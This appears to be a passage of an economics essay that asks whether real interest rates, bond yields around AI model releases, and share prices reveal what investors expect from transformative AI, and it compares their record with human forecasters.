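The table shows how many percentage points higher the 30-year real interest rate should be for each probability that investors assign to transformative AI. Chow and colleagues assumed that such AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone and otherwise raises economic growth to 30% a year.

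| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 |
| 50% by 2032, with the same yearly chance afterwards | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027, with the same yearly chance afterwards | 13 |

At the end of 2022, the American 30-year real interest rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors firmly rejected the prospect of transformative AI within ten years and did not think it especially likely within 30 to 50 years.

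The conclusion about ten years is much stronger than the one about 30. Suppose that, with probability *p*, an extra dollar will be worthless to bondholders within 30 years because they will be dead or extremely rich. A 30-year bond then loses a fraction *p* of its value, and its yearly rate rises by about −ln(1 − *p*)/30. The rise is only about one percentage point if *p* is 25%, and 2.3 points if it is 50%. Rates move that much for ordinary reasons. Between March and December 2022, the 30-year real rate rose by more than 1.6 points, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

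By 31 March 2026 the rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years, as Halperin said in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin still thought investors did not expect explosive growth in the next decade or two. But the same rate is consistent with two different beliefs about AI. The model predicts 2.8% if transformative AI has no chance of arriving, so 2.75% would mean that investors were ignoring it. In 2022, however, the model's prediction without AI was 1.2 points too high. If it is still too high by that amount, AI accounts for about 1.15 points of the 2026 rate, which corresponds to a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. This is the joint hypothesis problem again, since the belief we infer depends on which model of interest rates we trust.

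The historical evidence for the formula is reasonable but covers only ordinary growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, found that high real rates tended to precede fast growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. None of the four grew by anything like 30% a year, and the American data, which start in 1999, contain little more than two separate decades. The paper also found, from forecasts for 89 countries, that expected growth and real rates rise together.

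### Why rates might not rise

Uncertainty can cancel the effect of faster growth. If growth varies in a bell-shaped way around its average, the formula gains a term:

$$r=\rho+\sigma g-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\operatorname{Var}(g)$$

People save more when the future is less certain, which lowers interest rates. With *σ* at 2, a one-percentage-point increase in expected growth raises the real rate by two points. But if the standard deviation of growth is ten percentage points, this extra saving lowers the rate by two points, which cancels the increase.

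Interest rates also depend on who gets richer. Suppose AI makes shareholders' consumption grow rapidly while everyone else's shrinks 1% a year, and only the second group saves in government bonds. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, the real rate would be zero despite the boom. Caleb Maresca built a full model of this kind. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

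Chow and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and replied that richer people own more of the market and so influence interest rates more, and that 30% growth would hardly be possible without benefiting nearly everyone. This is a fair reply for 30% growth but less convincing for 11%. Small changes in the assumptions can also reverse the result. In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, and interest rates rise.

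Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", since it may also consist of new products instead of more of the old ones. If AI invents treatments that add decades of healthy life, people might want to save for them even if they expect to be rich. In *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one commenter accepts that we therefore can't read beliefs about AGI directly from interest rates. The commenter still considers low rates evidence that most investors do not expect AGI soon, because most people who expected to become much richer would probably value an extra dollar less. That seems right, but it makes interest rates only indirect evidence of what investors expect.

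### Bond yields around 30 model releases

Changes in rates after AI news could show which of these effects is stronger. In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi examined American government bonds before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields, the interest rates that bond prices imply, fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell.

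Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. To judge whether the falls in yields could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. The table shows the resulting p-values, adjusted for the number of bonds tested. A small p-value means that random dates rarely produced such a large change.

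| Releases | 15 trading days before and after | 30 trading days before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 17 that brought forecasts closer | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 |

This is fairly good evidence of a link between AI progress and falling yields, but the 30 releases amount to far fewer than 30 separate experiments. More than half came in 2025, and the longer windows overlap so much that an average trading day falls in more than two of them. Two models came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. When Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three dates, yields still fell around the faster-progress releases, though leaving out some combinations made the result statistically insignificant.

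The falls are the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts for news of faster progress. Andrews and Farboodi originally studied releases from 2023 and 2024, and in the 2025 version of their paper they interpreted the falls as lower expected growth or a lower chance of extreme outcomes, good or bad. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* answered the question in its title with "No". The 2026 version of the paper treats the 2025 interpretation as one of several and concludes that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

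The original interpretation is hard to believe. It implies that each release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points over 30 releases. Investors would have had to start in November 2022 with a chance of at least 2.93% a year, which is about 59% over 30 years. Yet interest rates were so low then that Chow and colleagues thought investors were barely considering AI. Alternatively, expected annual growth could have fallen by 1.47 points, but that would be a remarkable loss of confidence during an AI boom.

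### Safer government debt, or a difference between open and closed models

Faster growth could lower yields by making American government debt safer. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They cite official estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for ten years, the government would lose $572 billion of revenue but save only $43 billion of mandatory spending, such as pensions. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth raises the debt's value by $1.3 trillion and lowers yields by about 0.7 percentage points, although elsewhere in the paper they put the fall in yields at 1.01 points.

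On the lower figure, investors would need to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.013 points a year to explain the reported fall of 0.09 points in the 10-year yield. That is much easier to believe than a collapse in expected growth. But the calculation assumes that Congress would not use the extra revenue to cut taxes, which it did in 2001 and 2003. Official projections also show deficits for the next 30 years, so the debt's entire value depends on what happens after 2055.

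Andrews and Farboodi tested this explanation with credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. If AI news made American debt safer, this insurance should have become cheaper. The price of five-year swaps showed no strong pattern around the releases, although five-year bond yields fell. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also clearly fell. They should have fallen little if the explanation were instead that investors worried less about the government reducing its debt through inflation, which the swaps do not cover.

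Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that the response of long-term yields to AI model releases depends on which models researchers include. The study covered 47 models, 23 of which had open weights, meaning that anyone could download and run them. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one, so the releases had almost no effect when pooled. Investors may think that closed models enrich a few companies while open ones spread the gains and lead many firms to borrow and invest, but Björkegren could not establish this.

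The two studies disagree about what matters in a model release. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that made Metaculus forecasts earlier and those that made them later. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results hardly changed when they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open. More releases should help settle this. For now, researchers do not know whether good news about AI should raise or lower interest rates, so people who want to defer to bond investors cannot tell what those investors expect from AI.

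### Investors and other forecasters

Deferring to prices would also be justified if they had predicted AI better than anyone else. Other forecasters' records have not been strong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

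| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
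| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

One unexpected acceleration in AI could have caused most of these misses, so they are not independent. Forecasters have done well on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although the forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by 2026, and that Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion looked too high.

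If a share price already reflects a correct forecast, it should rise only about as fast as investors require. The steep rise in chip shares up to October 2026 therefore suggests that investors had also underestimated AI, or at least the demand for chips. But by late November, shares of the chip makers in the S&P 500 were back near where they had started the year. Investors' January expectations thus looked far too cautious in October but roughly right by late November. Software share prices are even harder to judge as forecasts, because they depend mostly on cash that the companies will earn after 2036.

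Bond prices have a better record on explosive economic growth. The low interest rates of 2022 implied that none was coming soon, and by the spring of 2026 the American economy was still growing only 2–3% a year. But most human forecasters got this right too, and bond investors would have done equally well if they had never heard of AI. Nothing so far shows that share or bond prices predicted AI better than the best human forecasters did.

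### What a fair scoring would need

To compare investors with forecasters fairly, both must answer the same question on the same date. Benchmark scores are unsuitable because an investor can be wrong about how AI will score on a mathematics test and still be right about a software company's profits. A better question would be whether a certain software vendor will have lower revenue in 2030 than in 2025. The scorer would have to decide in advance how to turn share prices into probabilities, including which discount rate to use. Otherwise, the scorer could easily choose a method afterwards that makes investors look wise or foolish.

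The scorer could then use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose prices imply a 20% chance that each vendor's revenue will fall, while forecasters say 5%. If a vendor's revenue does not fall, the price-implied forecast scores 0.04 and the forecasters score 0.0025. If it falls, the price-implied forecast scores 0.64 and the forecasters score 0.9025.

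If the true chance is 20%, the mean squared error over many vendors will be 0.16 for prices and about 0.18 for forecasters. But that gap would reach two standard errors only after about 114 independent cases, and the software industry can't provide nearly that many because its companies all face the same AI agents.

Forecasters can also look up share prices before they answer, so a tie in accuracy would not mean that their work was useless. People without special knowledge should rely on the price alone unless adding the forecasts to it improves the prediction.
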